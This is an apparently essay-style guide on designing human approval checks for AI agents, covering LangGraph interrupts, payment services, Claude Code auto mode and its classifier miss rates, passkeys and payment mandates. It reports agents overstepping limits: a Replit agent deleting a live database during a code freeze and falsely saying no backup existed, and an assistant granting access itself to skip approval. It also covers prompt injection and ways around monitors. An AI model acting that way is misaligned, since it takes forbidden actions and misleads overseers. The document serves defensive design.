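In LangGraph, one cause is a catch-all error handler that keeps the interrupt's exception from reaching the runtime. Suppose a developer wants to log any errors in the review node:

```python
def review(state):
    try:
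        approved = interrupt({
            "question": "Pay this invoice?",
            "supplier": state["supplier"],
            "amount": state["amount"],
            "account": state["account"],
        })
        if not approved:
            return Command(goto=END)
    except Exception as error:
        print(error)
    return Command(goto="pay_large")
```

The handler catches the interrupt as if it were an error, prints it, and lets the function continue to its last line. The graph then pays the invoice without asking anyone. A handler further up has the same effect. For example, a catch-all around the code that runs the tools will catch an interrupt raised inside a payment tool.

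LangChain recommends separating the interrupt call from code that may fail, or catching only specific exceptions such as a network error. The developer should also require explicit approval for payment and route every other outcome to END. A swallowed interrupt would then leave an invoice unpaid, which is much easier to fix than an unapproved payment.

The other cause is a breakpoint that the calling program has to request. The company's web server might pass `interrupt_before=["pay_large"]` with every call, while a nightly job that uses the same graph does not, so only the web server's runs pause before a large payment. The graph's definition doesn't show this difference because the setting is part of the call.

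A simple test catches both faults. It gives the graph a large invoice and a fake bank, and checks that the run stops before any transfer:

```python
def test_large_payment_pauses():
    config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "test-1"}}
    result = graph.invoke({"invoice": large_invoice}, config)
    assert result["__interrupt__"]
    assert fake_bank.transfers == []
```

The developer needs one such test for each approval step, and has to start the graph the same way each production program does. These tests become hard to maintain as more programs use the graph, which is a reason to add another check outside it.

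### Checking approval where the credential is

In computer security, the principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to a protected resource. The component that does the checking, called a reference monitor, has to run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to test thoroughly. These ideas date from the 1970s, when the resources were mostly files and memory, but they apply equally well to a bank account.

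An approval step in a graph is a poor reference monitor because it runs only when execution reaches it, anyone who edits the graph can remove it, and testing it means testing the routers and nodes around it. Moving the interrupt into the payment tool helps, but any other code that can read the bank credential can make payments without calling the tool.

The company can go further and give the credential only to a small payment service, which refuses any large transfer that has no unused approval:

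```python
def transfer(request):
    if request.amount > 500:
        if not approvals.redeem(request.approval_id, request.payment_id):
            raise PermissionError("No unused approval for this payment")
    bank.create_transfer(request.account, request.amount,
                         key=request.payment_id)
```

The `redeem` function ties an approval to the first payment identifier that arrives with it and then returns true only for that identifier, so a retry of the same payment goes through but a different payment with the same approval fails. The function has to look up and mark the approval in one atomic database operation, or two simultaneous requests could both find it unused. The service also needs to check that a person gave the approval and that it was for this supplier, amount and account.

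This is the same two-state automaton, run at the moment of payment. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor which can only release or refuse an action must base its decision on what has happened so far. Single-use approval suits such a monitor, because the service can check its own records for an unused approval. The service doesn't need to know which path the graph took, so undeclared edges, misnamed nodes and swallowed interrupts cannot get an unapproved large payment past it.

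Several recent designs similarly keep the credential away from the agent. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a broker stands between the agent and a company's cloud infrastructure, and every path that can change the infrastructure rejects credentials other than the broker's. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that releases an action to a tool only if the policy allows it. For web requests, the monitor can add the credential on the server, so the agent never has to hold it.

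The remaining danger is a route to the bank that nobody thought of. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that can reach the same resource through a screen, a command line, a script or a programming interface. In one example, a permission dialog has a proper check, but an equivalent command changes the same data without one. The paper's method lists every route to a protected effect and verifies that each passes through an enforcement point, which applies the coverage test to a whole installation instead of one graph. An agent receives a ticket for one route, and the system accepts it only once, at the point where the effect occurs. Presenting the ticket on another route cancels it.

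Zhu and Wang tried this on a model system with 60 routes, where the coverage checks rejected all 24 deliberately broken versions. They state that their proofs assume the list of routes matches the real system. For the accounts department, that list would have to include the bank's website and any old script that still contains a password, and somebody has to look for them.

The deletion test is still needed when a payment service refuses unapproved payments. If the graph has a path around the review, the service will refuse the payment, but the manager never receives the request and the invoice stays unpaid. The deletion test finds that path before the supplier complains. *Kairos* adds that the monitor has to tell the agent about a refusal. Otherwise the agent may act as if the payment had succeeded and tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

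## What should decide whether a person is asked?

The repaired invoice graph has coverage for large payments, but it still needs a way to determine which payments need review. Its router compares the amount with $500. Other systems rely on a sentence in the prompt, the model's own judgement, a risk label on the tool, or a second model that classifies each action.

| What decides | What it reads | Who can change that data | What happens when it errs |
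|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | everything in the model's context | the user, and anyone whose text the agent reads | the action runs |
| The model's own judgement | the same context | the same people | the action runs |
| A fixed rule | a few fields of the state | whoever or whatever fills those fields | every similar case goes wrong in the same way |
| A tool's risk label | the tool's description | the tool's provider | every call to a mislabelled tool skips the question |
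| A separate classifier | whatever its developer passes to it | often the user and the agent | some dangerous actions run, and some harmless ones don't |

### Instructions and the model's own judgement

A company could leave out the review node and instead write "always ask before paying more than $500" in the agent's prompt. An accident from July 2025 shows that an agent can ignore such an instruction. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, an online programming service. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin's directives had included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying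 that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he had posted about the problem.

The damage was smaller than the first reports suggested. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the product was a demo app and that a backup existed, although the agent had told Lemkin otherwise. He still lost about 100 hours of work.

As far as these reports show, the freeze existed only as text. An instruction is part of the model's input and makes some outputs more likely. Repeating it may make the model more likely to comply, but the agent still has access to the database, and the software that carries out its commands doesn't check for permission. An interrupt, by contrast, stops the run regardless of what the model has written.

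Replit had been using one database for preview, testing and production. Its remedy was to separate them, which didn't depend on better instructions. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, changes to new apps now go to a development database, and developers have to move them into production by hand.

Written preferences can also fail less dramatically. *Hedwig* (2026) compares its approval system for coding agents with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code had a file of the developer's preferences but asked about only two of the four operations the developer wanted to review. Four operations are far too few to estimate a rate.

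If the user hasn't said when to ask, the model has to judge for itself. But one misunderstanding can cause both the wrong action and the failure to ask, because a model that is confident it has understood the request has no reason to check. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it.

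Models also differ greatly in how often they hold back. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two models without any approval system on 682 programming tasks, each with a hidden danger. One model caused the harm in 19.7% of the tasks and declined or paused for the user in 9.1%. The other caused it in 52.7% and held back in only 1.0%. These tasks are much more dangerous than ordinary work, but the gap means a company that relies on the model's judgement may change its approval policy whenever it changes its model.

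### What a rule reads

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same data, but that data may be unreliable. In the invoice graph, the router's only information is the amount, which a language model reads from a document that the supplier wrote.

A misread amount is less dangerous if the router and the bank use the same number, because the $500 limit still caps what can leave the account without review. If the model reads $1,200 as $120, the company pays $120 and the supplier complains. The limit fails when the number the router checks doesn't reflect the value of the payment. An invoice for £480 is worth well over $500, but a router that compares only the numbers sends it straight to payment.

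Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose the amount is illegible and the program stores it as NaN, the special value for "not a number". In Python the test `amount > 500` is then false, so the invoice counts as small. The bank would presumably refuse to transfer NaN dollars, but a rule for deleting records or sending messages might have no such backstop. It is safer to define the cases that may skip review and send everything else to a person:

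```python
def route(state):
    if state["currency"] == "USD" and 0 < state["amount"] <= 500:
        return "pay_small"
    return "review"
```

Rules about who gets the money need more care. If a company exempts known suppliers from approval and the rule checks only the name on the invoice, a fraudster can pass it by using a known supplier's name with their own account number. The rule should instead look up the account number in the company's own supplier records, and the agent should not be able to edit those records without approval. Otherwise the agent could add a new account and then pay it.

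A similar gap exists for commands. Wu and colleagues describe two projects in which an agent proposes the same command to delete old build files and recompile the program. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in the other it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. A rule based only on the text of the command therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

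Their system, Caper, gets better data by running the command first. It takes a snapshot of an isolated container (a self-contained copy of the working environment), runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed and what the command tried to read or send. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

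To test the approach, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then varied what the approving model could read:

| What the model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| the same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
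| the same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model could tell the twins apart only when it observed the effects. When it had to predict them, it prevented slightly more harm but also blocked most of the harmless commands, and a person who received all those false alarms would probably soon stop reading them.

Caper can't test a payment this way, because restoring a container doesn't bring money back. For payments, the company has to get its data from records it controls, such as purchase orders and the supplier list.

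### Many small payments

A rule can also fail even when its data is accurate, because it checks only one action at a time. Twenty invoices of $480 total $9,600, but none of them triggers a $500 rule. This can happen by accident. An agent stuck in a loop could pay the same monthly fee twenty times, or a supplier might split a large job into small bills for ordinary reasons. A dishonest supplier who knows the limit could also split bills on purpose to stay under it.

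The remedy is a cumulative limit. The company keeps a running total of what the agent has paid without review, and asks a person before making any payment that would take the total over the limit. With a limit of $2,000 per account in any 30 days, the first four $480 payments go through and bring the total to $1,920. The fifth would bring it to $2,400, so it goes to the manager. In this example, the most one account can receive without review falls from $9,600 to $1,920.

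```python
def may_skip_review(payment):
    if payment.currency != "USD" or not 0 < payment.amount <= 500:
        return False
    return ledger.reserve(
        account=payment.account,
        amount=payment.amount,
        payment_id=payment.payment_id,
        limit=2000,
        days=30,
    )
```

The `reserve` function adds the payment to the running total and returns true, or returns false if the payment doesn't fit. Several details matter here:

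- Like `redeem` in the payment service, the function has to check and update its record in one atomic operation.
- It should count each payment identifier once, so that a retry doesn't use up the allowance twice.
- The ledger has to live outside the graph's state, because a total kept there would start again from zero in every new thread.
- The 30 days should be a rolling window. With calendar months, an account could receive almost $2,000 on January 31 and the same again on February 1.

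The company also needs a limit across all accounts, since twenty accounts with $480 each would all stay under the per-account limit. When the fifth invoice reaches the manager, the request should list the earlier four, because a single $480 bill looks harmless and the total is the reason for asking.

Other kinds of harm are harder to add up than money. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could split a harmful change across commands that each look benign, but their tests include no such case. The risk of leaking private data depends on which actions are combined, not on a total. An agent might read confidential prices, then open a supplier's web page that contains planted instructions, and send an email. A rule could record the first two events and require approval for any outgoing message after them.

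### Risk labels on tools

Many agents get their tools from outside providers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's application, the client, calls them. The server can attach annotations that describe each tool's behaviour, and a client can use them to decide whether to ask the user. A post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four such labels and their defaults:

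| Label | Question | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | yes |

A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. The maintainers say that many servers provide no labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

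The provider writes the labels, and the protocol does not ensure that they are true. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the protocol's C# library, tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

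The protocol's designers argued over whether untrusted labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use information that it cannot trust. The answer depends on whether the label would add or remove a question. A client that believes a false warning asks the user an unnecessary question, but one that believes a false "read-only" label runs a protected action without approval. I would not let an untrusted label remove a question. A developer who wants labels to do that can examine each tool and then write the labels in the application's own configuration.

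Even an accurate label can't always determine whether a person should be asked, because it applies to the tool rather than to each call. A payment tool has the same label for a $20 bill as for a $20,000 one. The Model Context Protocol maintainers also point out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. They recommend network controls or isolation wherever a developer needs a guarantee.

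### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a separate classifier. Anthropic describes three routes for an action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions that the user has exempted with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later through version control.
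3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools.

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output of tools, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

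The check has two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review on shared systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduces a stricter category, the hard deny, for actions such as sending secrets outside. The classifier should never approve these, even at the user's request, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

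After a block, the run normally continues without waiting for a person. The agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface, the process stops because there is nobody to ask.

These counters are a kind of cumulative limit, but they count refusals rather than effects. Twenty small payments that the classifier allowed would leave both counters at zero, so an agent with access to money would still need a spending limit.

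### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in employees' real sessions. It missed 17%, or about nine. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the change's history.

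Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. The 7% figure covers both attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements and attacks it had never received. Among the attacks it had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were built to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

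Independent results are less favourable, though they measure different things. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were of a kind that never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Their test, run in or before April 2026, also predates the later improvements.

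Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October with another company's model as the classifier, so their result reflects the design more than Anthropic's model. The harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with a hidden danger. When they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept the same agent and approving model, this fell to 6.9%, again because of a change in what the approver could read.

Auto mode has become much more common. Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, but a project's own settings file can't switch it on. This stops strangers from deciding how much oversight users get when they download a project. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production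 systems, although in its own study auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

### Exempting what users always approve

Designers who want fewer interruptions often exempt the actions that users always approve. Claude Code's users already do this themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had exempted general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

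These exemptions cover much more than the user has approved. A user may exempt Python scripts after approving fifty harmless ones, but the exemption also covers the next script, whatever it contains. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules while it is on.

Approvals may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the approval rate alone can't show whether requests are safe or users are careless. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose they never reject a good request. The rejection rate is then b × c, where b is the share of requests that are bad and c is the share of bad requests that users catch. A rejection rate of 3% fits equally well if 3% of requests are bad and users catch them all, or if 6% are bad and users catch half, approving as many bad requests as they reject.

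Anthropic suspects habit, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree in some settings. This makes habit more plausible but doesn't establish it, because people may reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, whereas a permission prompt often concerns a routine command with nothing to object to.

A company can get better evidence by having someone carefully check a random sample of approved payments against the contracts and bank records. If the checker finds nothing wrong in 300 payments, the true share of bad ones is probably below 1%. This follows from a standard statistical rule that divides three by the sample size to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the amount at stake. At that rate, the expected loss is at most about $5 on a $480 payment but up to $500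 on a $50,000 payment, which is more than a few minutes of a manager's time costs.

The exemption should also be no wider than the evidence. A year of correct rent payments can justify exempting "rent of $480, once a month, to the landlord's account on file", but not "payments to known suppliers". *Hedwig* applies a similar principle to code, letting the agent skip review of low-risk plans after a history of approvals but keeping checks on structurally risky changes, such as those to interfaces that other programs use. The company can also keep sending the manager a few randomly chosen exempt payments to find out if they stop being safe.

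## How can a system know that a person gave the approval?

When the router sends the $1,200 invoice to review, the graph pauses and later receives the value `True`. A forged approval is a yes that the system accepts although no authorized person gave it. This can happen even when the invoice is genuine and nobody meant any harm, for example because of a misread chat message or a bug in another program.

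An agent can also bypass approval out of eagerness. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. An agent like that should not be able to supply its own approval.

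### Why a report of consent is not proof

Suppose the company drops the review node and lets the agent ask for approval in a chat. The manager writes "looks fine", and the agent calls the payment tool. The only evidence of approval is the model's interpretation of the chat. The manager may have meant only the layout of the invoice. The chat also contains text from other people, such as an invoice with the words "approved by management", which reaches the model as input in the same way as the manager's message.

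A field in the graph's state is not much better. LangChain's simplest approval example returns the reviewer's answer as a state field called `approved`. A payment node that reads this field later cannot determine which node wrote it. If the read node copies everything the model extracts from an invoice into the state, a supplier's form with a box marked "approved" could fill the field before the manager has seen anything. The review node in the invoice graph avoids this by choosing the next node directly from the return value of `interrupt()`.

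If another agent reports that the manager has agreed, that report is also just text from a model. To prove that a person gave the approval, it has to come with evidence that no agent could have produced.

### Three checks on a resume value

The resume value doesn't carry such evidence by itself. Nor does the thread identifier, since a name like "invoices-42" is easy to guess. The application therefore has to check the form of the answer, the identity of the caller, and the caller's authority to approve this payment:

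| What arrives | Right form? | Authenticated caller? | Authority to approve $1,200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "maybe" from the manager | no | yes | yes |
| `True` from an unknown script | yes | no | no |
| `True` from a signed-in intern | yes | yes | no |
| `True` from the manager | yes | yes | yes |

A typed response schema performs only the check in the second column, and a plain JSON Schema dictionary doesn't enforce even that. The typed check also accepts some values of the wrong type. Pydantic, a Python library that LangGraph can use for validation, converts them by default, so the text "yes" becomes `True`. After an invalid answer, the caller can try again with the same thread identifier.

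A forged answer can also change the action it approves. In LangChain's email example, the resume value can replace the email's recipient, subject and body.

The other two checks belong in the program that receives the manager's answer:

```python
def answer_request(request_id, http_request):
    person = sign_in.authenticate(http_request)
    payment = pending_payments[request_id]
    if not may_approve(person, payment):
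        raise PermissionError("This person cannot approve this payment")
    decision = Decision.model_validate_json(http_request.body)
    approvals.record(request_id, person.id, decision.approved)
    config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": payment.thread_id}}
    graph.invoke(Command(resume=decision.approved), config)

def may_approve(person, payment):
    return (person.is_employee
            and person.id != payment.requested_by
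            and person.approval_limit >= payment.amount)
```

`Decision` is a typed schema with a true-or-false field. The function passes on only that field, because Python would treat the whole object as true even after a rejection.

These checks are useless if the agent can bypass the function. An agent that can run code on the same server might call `graph.invoke` itself or edit the saved state. The payment service should therefore look up the approval in a store that only this function can write to, instead of treating the resumed graph as proof of approval.

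### Who may approve

A signed-in session identifies a person but doesn't establish what that person may approve. Vuppala illustrates this with Emily, a fictional employee who asks an assistant for access to a customer dashboard. Emily first confirms that the assistant has understood her request, and then the person responsible for the dashboard decides whether she gets access. Both say yes, but Emily's yes only permits the assistant to file the request. A system that stores only "approved: true" can easily confuse the two approvals.

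The invoice graph needs the same separation between requester and approver. An employee who tells the agent to pay a supplier shouldn't also approve the payment, so `may_approve` compares the two identities. The comparison fails if the agent works under the manager's account, because the system records the agent's requests and the manager's approvals under one name. Biometric Update points to OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard that lets an agent act for a user under its own identity, with both identities on record.

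The agent shouldn't be able to choose its approver. The application can select one from the company's records according to the request's amount and department, and the agent should have no permission to edit those records. Otherwise the agent could raise an intern's approval limit and send the intern the request.

In Vuppala's design, the service that changes access rights first reads the approved details from the workflow record and rechecks the approver's authority. In the accounts department, this would catch the case where a manager approves a payment but moves to another job before it goes out.

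Separating duties is harder in a small business, where the owner may request, approve and record every payment. The owner can still keep the agent's account separate from their own, so that the agent at least cannot approve its own requests.

### Could the agent produce the same evidence?

A trusted path shows a person a request and collects the answer through a channel that the agent cannot alter or use to answer the request itself. The idea is older than AI agents. On Windows, for example, ordinary programs cannot intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete, so a user who presses it before signing in knows that the password screen comes from the operating system.

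Whether a channel is a trusted path depends on what the agent can reach:

| Channel | Could the agent produce the same evidence? | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | yes, if it can write to the conversation or decides what counts as a yes | a few words |
| Signed-in session | yes, if it operates the user's browser or can read the session's credentials | a click |
| Second device | not unless it also controls that device or the user's account | a phone within reach, and an interruption |
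| Passkey or hardware key | not if it cannot operate the key; possibly if software on the agent's own computer holds it | setting up, carrying and replacing the key |

A chat can be safer than the table suggests if the application handles the answer in ordinary code. Many chat services let a program post a message with an "approve" button, and the service reports which account pressed it. This is about as strong as a signed-in session, provided the program checks that the report came from the chat service.

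A session is weak evidence of human approval when an agent works in the manager's own browser, because the agent's clicks carry the same session credentials as the manager's and the server can't tell them apart. Biometric Update considers a session sufficient for routine requests. For riskier ones, it recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. That seems reasonable if the agent runs on a server with its own account. If the agent can operate the manager's browser, I would not accept a session for any protected action.

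An application that accepts approval through several channels is only as secure as the weakest one. If a manager normally uses a hardware key but can reply by email after losing it, an agent with access to the mailbox can send that reply. If the manager can register a new key through an emailed link, the agent can use that link to register a key of its own.

### Approval on a second device

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify how a program can ask for consent and a user can give it on another device. Developers call the standard CIBA. For the $1,200 invoice, it could work as follows:

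1. The payment service proves its own identity to an identity provider, such as the company's sign-in system, and names the manager.
2. The provider returns a random request identifier with an expiry time, and sends a prompt to the manager's phone.
3. The manager signs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. The payment service proves its identity again and collects the result. The provider checks that it issued the identifier to this service, and accepts the identifier for only one successful collection.

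The provider can also notify the service when the result is ready. The service then has to check that the notification contains the secret token it sent with the original request. Without this check, any program that can reach the service's address could send a false notice of approval.

A successful result shows that the provider authenticated the named user and received their consent. The service can request a particular strength of authentication, but the provider makes the final choice, so the service should check the information about the method in the result. It should also check that the identity in the result is the manager's.

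CIBA proves less about what the manager agreed to. The request can include a short "binding message", such as a code, which appears on both devices so that the user can match the prompt to the transaction. The message is optional in CIBA, but ConnectID (2026), a profile of the standard for an Australian identity scheme, requires it as a statement of purpose. Matching codes confirm that both screens belong to the same request, but the codes can also match when the invoice is fraudulent.

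Since the program starts the exchange, a faulty agent could also keep sending prompts until the manager taps "approve" to make them stop. Fernandez and colleagues describe an optional defence against unsolicited prompts: a user code, which is a secret that the user must enter before the provider sends anything to the phone. The program must ask for the code each time and must not store it. But if the manager types the code into the agent's chat, the agent has it too.

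CIBA requests also expire. In an example in the specification, the identifier lasts 120 seconds, but a manager may not look at the invoice for days. The application can avoid this problem by starting the request only when the manager opens the invoice.

### Passkeys and hardware keys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with an authenticator, such as a phone, a laptop's security chip or a small USB device. Websites use passkeys through Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to the blog self-issued, the third version of WebAuthn is now a completed standard. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), published in September, is the first public draft of the fourth version.

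To collect an approval, the payment service sends the manager's browser a fresh random number called a challenge. The authenticator requires a gesture from the manager, such as a fingerprint or PIN, before it signs the challenge with the private key. The service verifies the signature with the public key. Each key works only for the service that registered it, so a fake website can't use the manager's passkey for the real site.

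The signed data includes two flags. "User present" means that someone made a simple gesture such as a touch, and "user verified" means that the authenticator also checked a PIN or biometric. A payment service should require the "verified" flag, because anyone near an unattended USB key can touch it. The service should also create a new challenge for each payment and accept it only once. Otherwise it could accept the manager's signature from this morning's sign-in as an approval this afternoon.

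An agent that controls the browser can start this process, but it can't press the manager's finger to a sensor. It may be able to do more if software holds the key. According to CADE's *W3C proposes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard*, a passkey can be stored on a device, in a password manager or on a physical security key. An unlocked password manager on the computer that the agent operates offers much less protection than a security key in the manager's pocket. A company can use attestation, a signed statement from the authenticator about its own properties, to accept only hardware it trusts. Employees then have to carry that hardware, and the company has to replace any that is lost.

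A valid signature still doesn't show why the manager approved. It would be the same if a colleague had threatened the manager, or if the manager had touched the sensor without reading the request. Requiring a second approver makes coercion harder, because someone would have to pressure two people, but both approvers could still be careless. The browser's prompt also typically names the website but not the payment, so the manager may mistake it for an ordinary sign-in. Tying the signature to the payment the manager saw is a separate problem.

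### What a payment mandate proves

When an agent shops for a consumer, the merchant and the payment provider need evidence of consent from someone they may never have dealt with. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it as mandates, which are signed statements of what the user authorized. Google has contributed AP2 for standardization to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related format for proving to banks and merchants what a user approved.

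AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text changes what an agent does. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and keeps agents out of the consent step. The user approves the purchase on a "Trusted Surface", an interface that displays it and creates the signed mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows only deterministic code in this interface, with no language model. Merchants and payment providers then verify the mandates before they act. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, requires a merchant to refuse a checkout that lacks a mandate if both sides have agreed to use mandates.

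What a valid mandate proves depends on whose key signed it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls one key `user_sk`, which looks like the user's secret key, but in one of the protocol's two trust models it belongs to the company that provides the agent. The possibilities are:

| Key that signed the purchase | What the signature shows |
|---|---|
| a credential that an outside issuer gave the user | an interface the issuer vouches for obtained the user's consent |
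| the agent provider's key | the agent's own provider vouches that the user consented |
| the agent's key | the agent chose this purchase, under limits that the user approved earlier |

The last row applies when the user isn't present. The user approves an "open" mandate, for example to buy a particular pair of shoes for up to $100, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for the actual purchase. The verifier can check the purchase against the limits, but no person has approved the purchase itself. A merchant that cannot match the purchase to the limits can return an error and bring the user back to approve it directly.

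The provider needs to guard its key especially carefully, because a merchant cannot tell a signature that followed real consent from one that the agent obtained on its own. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the provider to ensure that the agent can neither access this key nor use it without the Trusted Surface. Blocking access alone is not enough, because an agent that can send requests to the secure hardware holding the key can get valid signatures without ever reading the key.

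AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's own key. This prevents planted text from making the model sign several purchases under one permission.

In a dispute, the mandates and the signed receipts from the merchant and payment processor can establish what each party authorized. They are much better evidence than a chat log. But like a passkey signature, a mandate doesn't show that the user read the terms or agreed freely, and its value as evidence depends on the Trusted Surface having displayed the terms accurately.

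### Approval relayed between agents

An approval can pass through several agents before it reaches the code that acts on it. Suppose a purchasing agent asks the head of purchasing about an order and gets the reply "fine, if they drop the price to $1,000". It tells the accounts agent that the order is approved, and the accounts agent pays the original $1,200. The purchasing agent dropped the condition when it summarized the reply, though neither agent lied or disobeyed an instruction.

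In a better design, the head of purchasing approves the order through a trusted path, and the application stores an approval record. The agents pass along only the record's identifier, which the payment service uses to look up the original. If the agents lose the identifier or send the wrong one, the service refuses the payment. Nothing they write can turn a conditional approval into an unconditional one.

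If the two agents belong to different companies, they may not share an approval store, so the request has to include a signed approval. The approval should name the agent that may use it, because otherwise any program that obtains a copy can use it. AP2's open mandates therefore include the agent's public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can complete the purchase.

This protection makes delegation harder. If the first agent gives its private key to a second, the merchant can no longer determine which of them acted. AP2's current specification does not cover delegating mandates from one shopping agent to another. Until a standard does, the second agent should ask the user for separate approval, even though the user must then answer twice.

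## How can an approval be tied to the action that runs?

Even if the right manager approves the $1,200 invoice on a phone that the agent can't touch, the company can still make a payment that the manager never agreed to. The request may have described the payment wrongly, or something may change the payment after the manager has answered. Both problems are older than AI agents, and much of the solution comes from digital signatures and online banking.

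### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature covers a string of bits, but the signer sees only one of several possible representations of those bits, produced by a program. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues therefore call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" intrinsically wrong as a description. For example, a text document can contain a small program that displays a different figure next week, and the signature will still be valid because the bits haven't changed.

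The goal of "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is for the display to match what the signature covers. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) argues that an ordinary computer can't be trusted to achieve this, because in practice it is extremely difficult to tell whether someone has tampered with it. The paper's method works directly only for plain ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation). Richer formatting would first need a precise layout language. A payment request avoids this problem because it fits into a few lines of plain text.

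In the invoice graph, the "bits" are the values the payment service sends to the bank, and the display is the form the manager reads. If the agent writes the question, perhaps "Pay the usual paper order?", the manager is judging the agent's description and may never see that the account is new. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by altering what its signers saw when they approved a transaction, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

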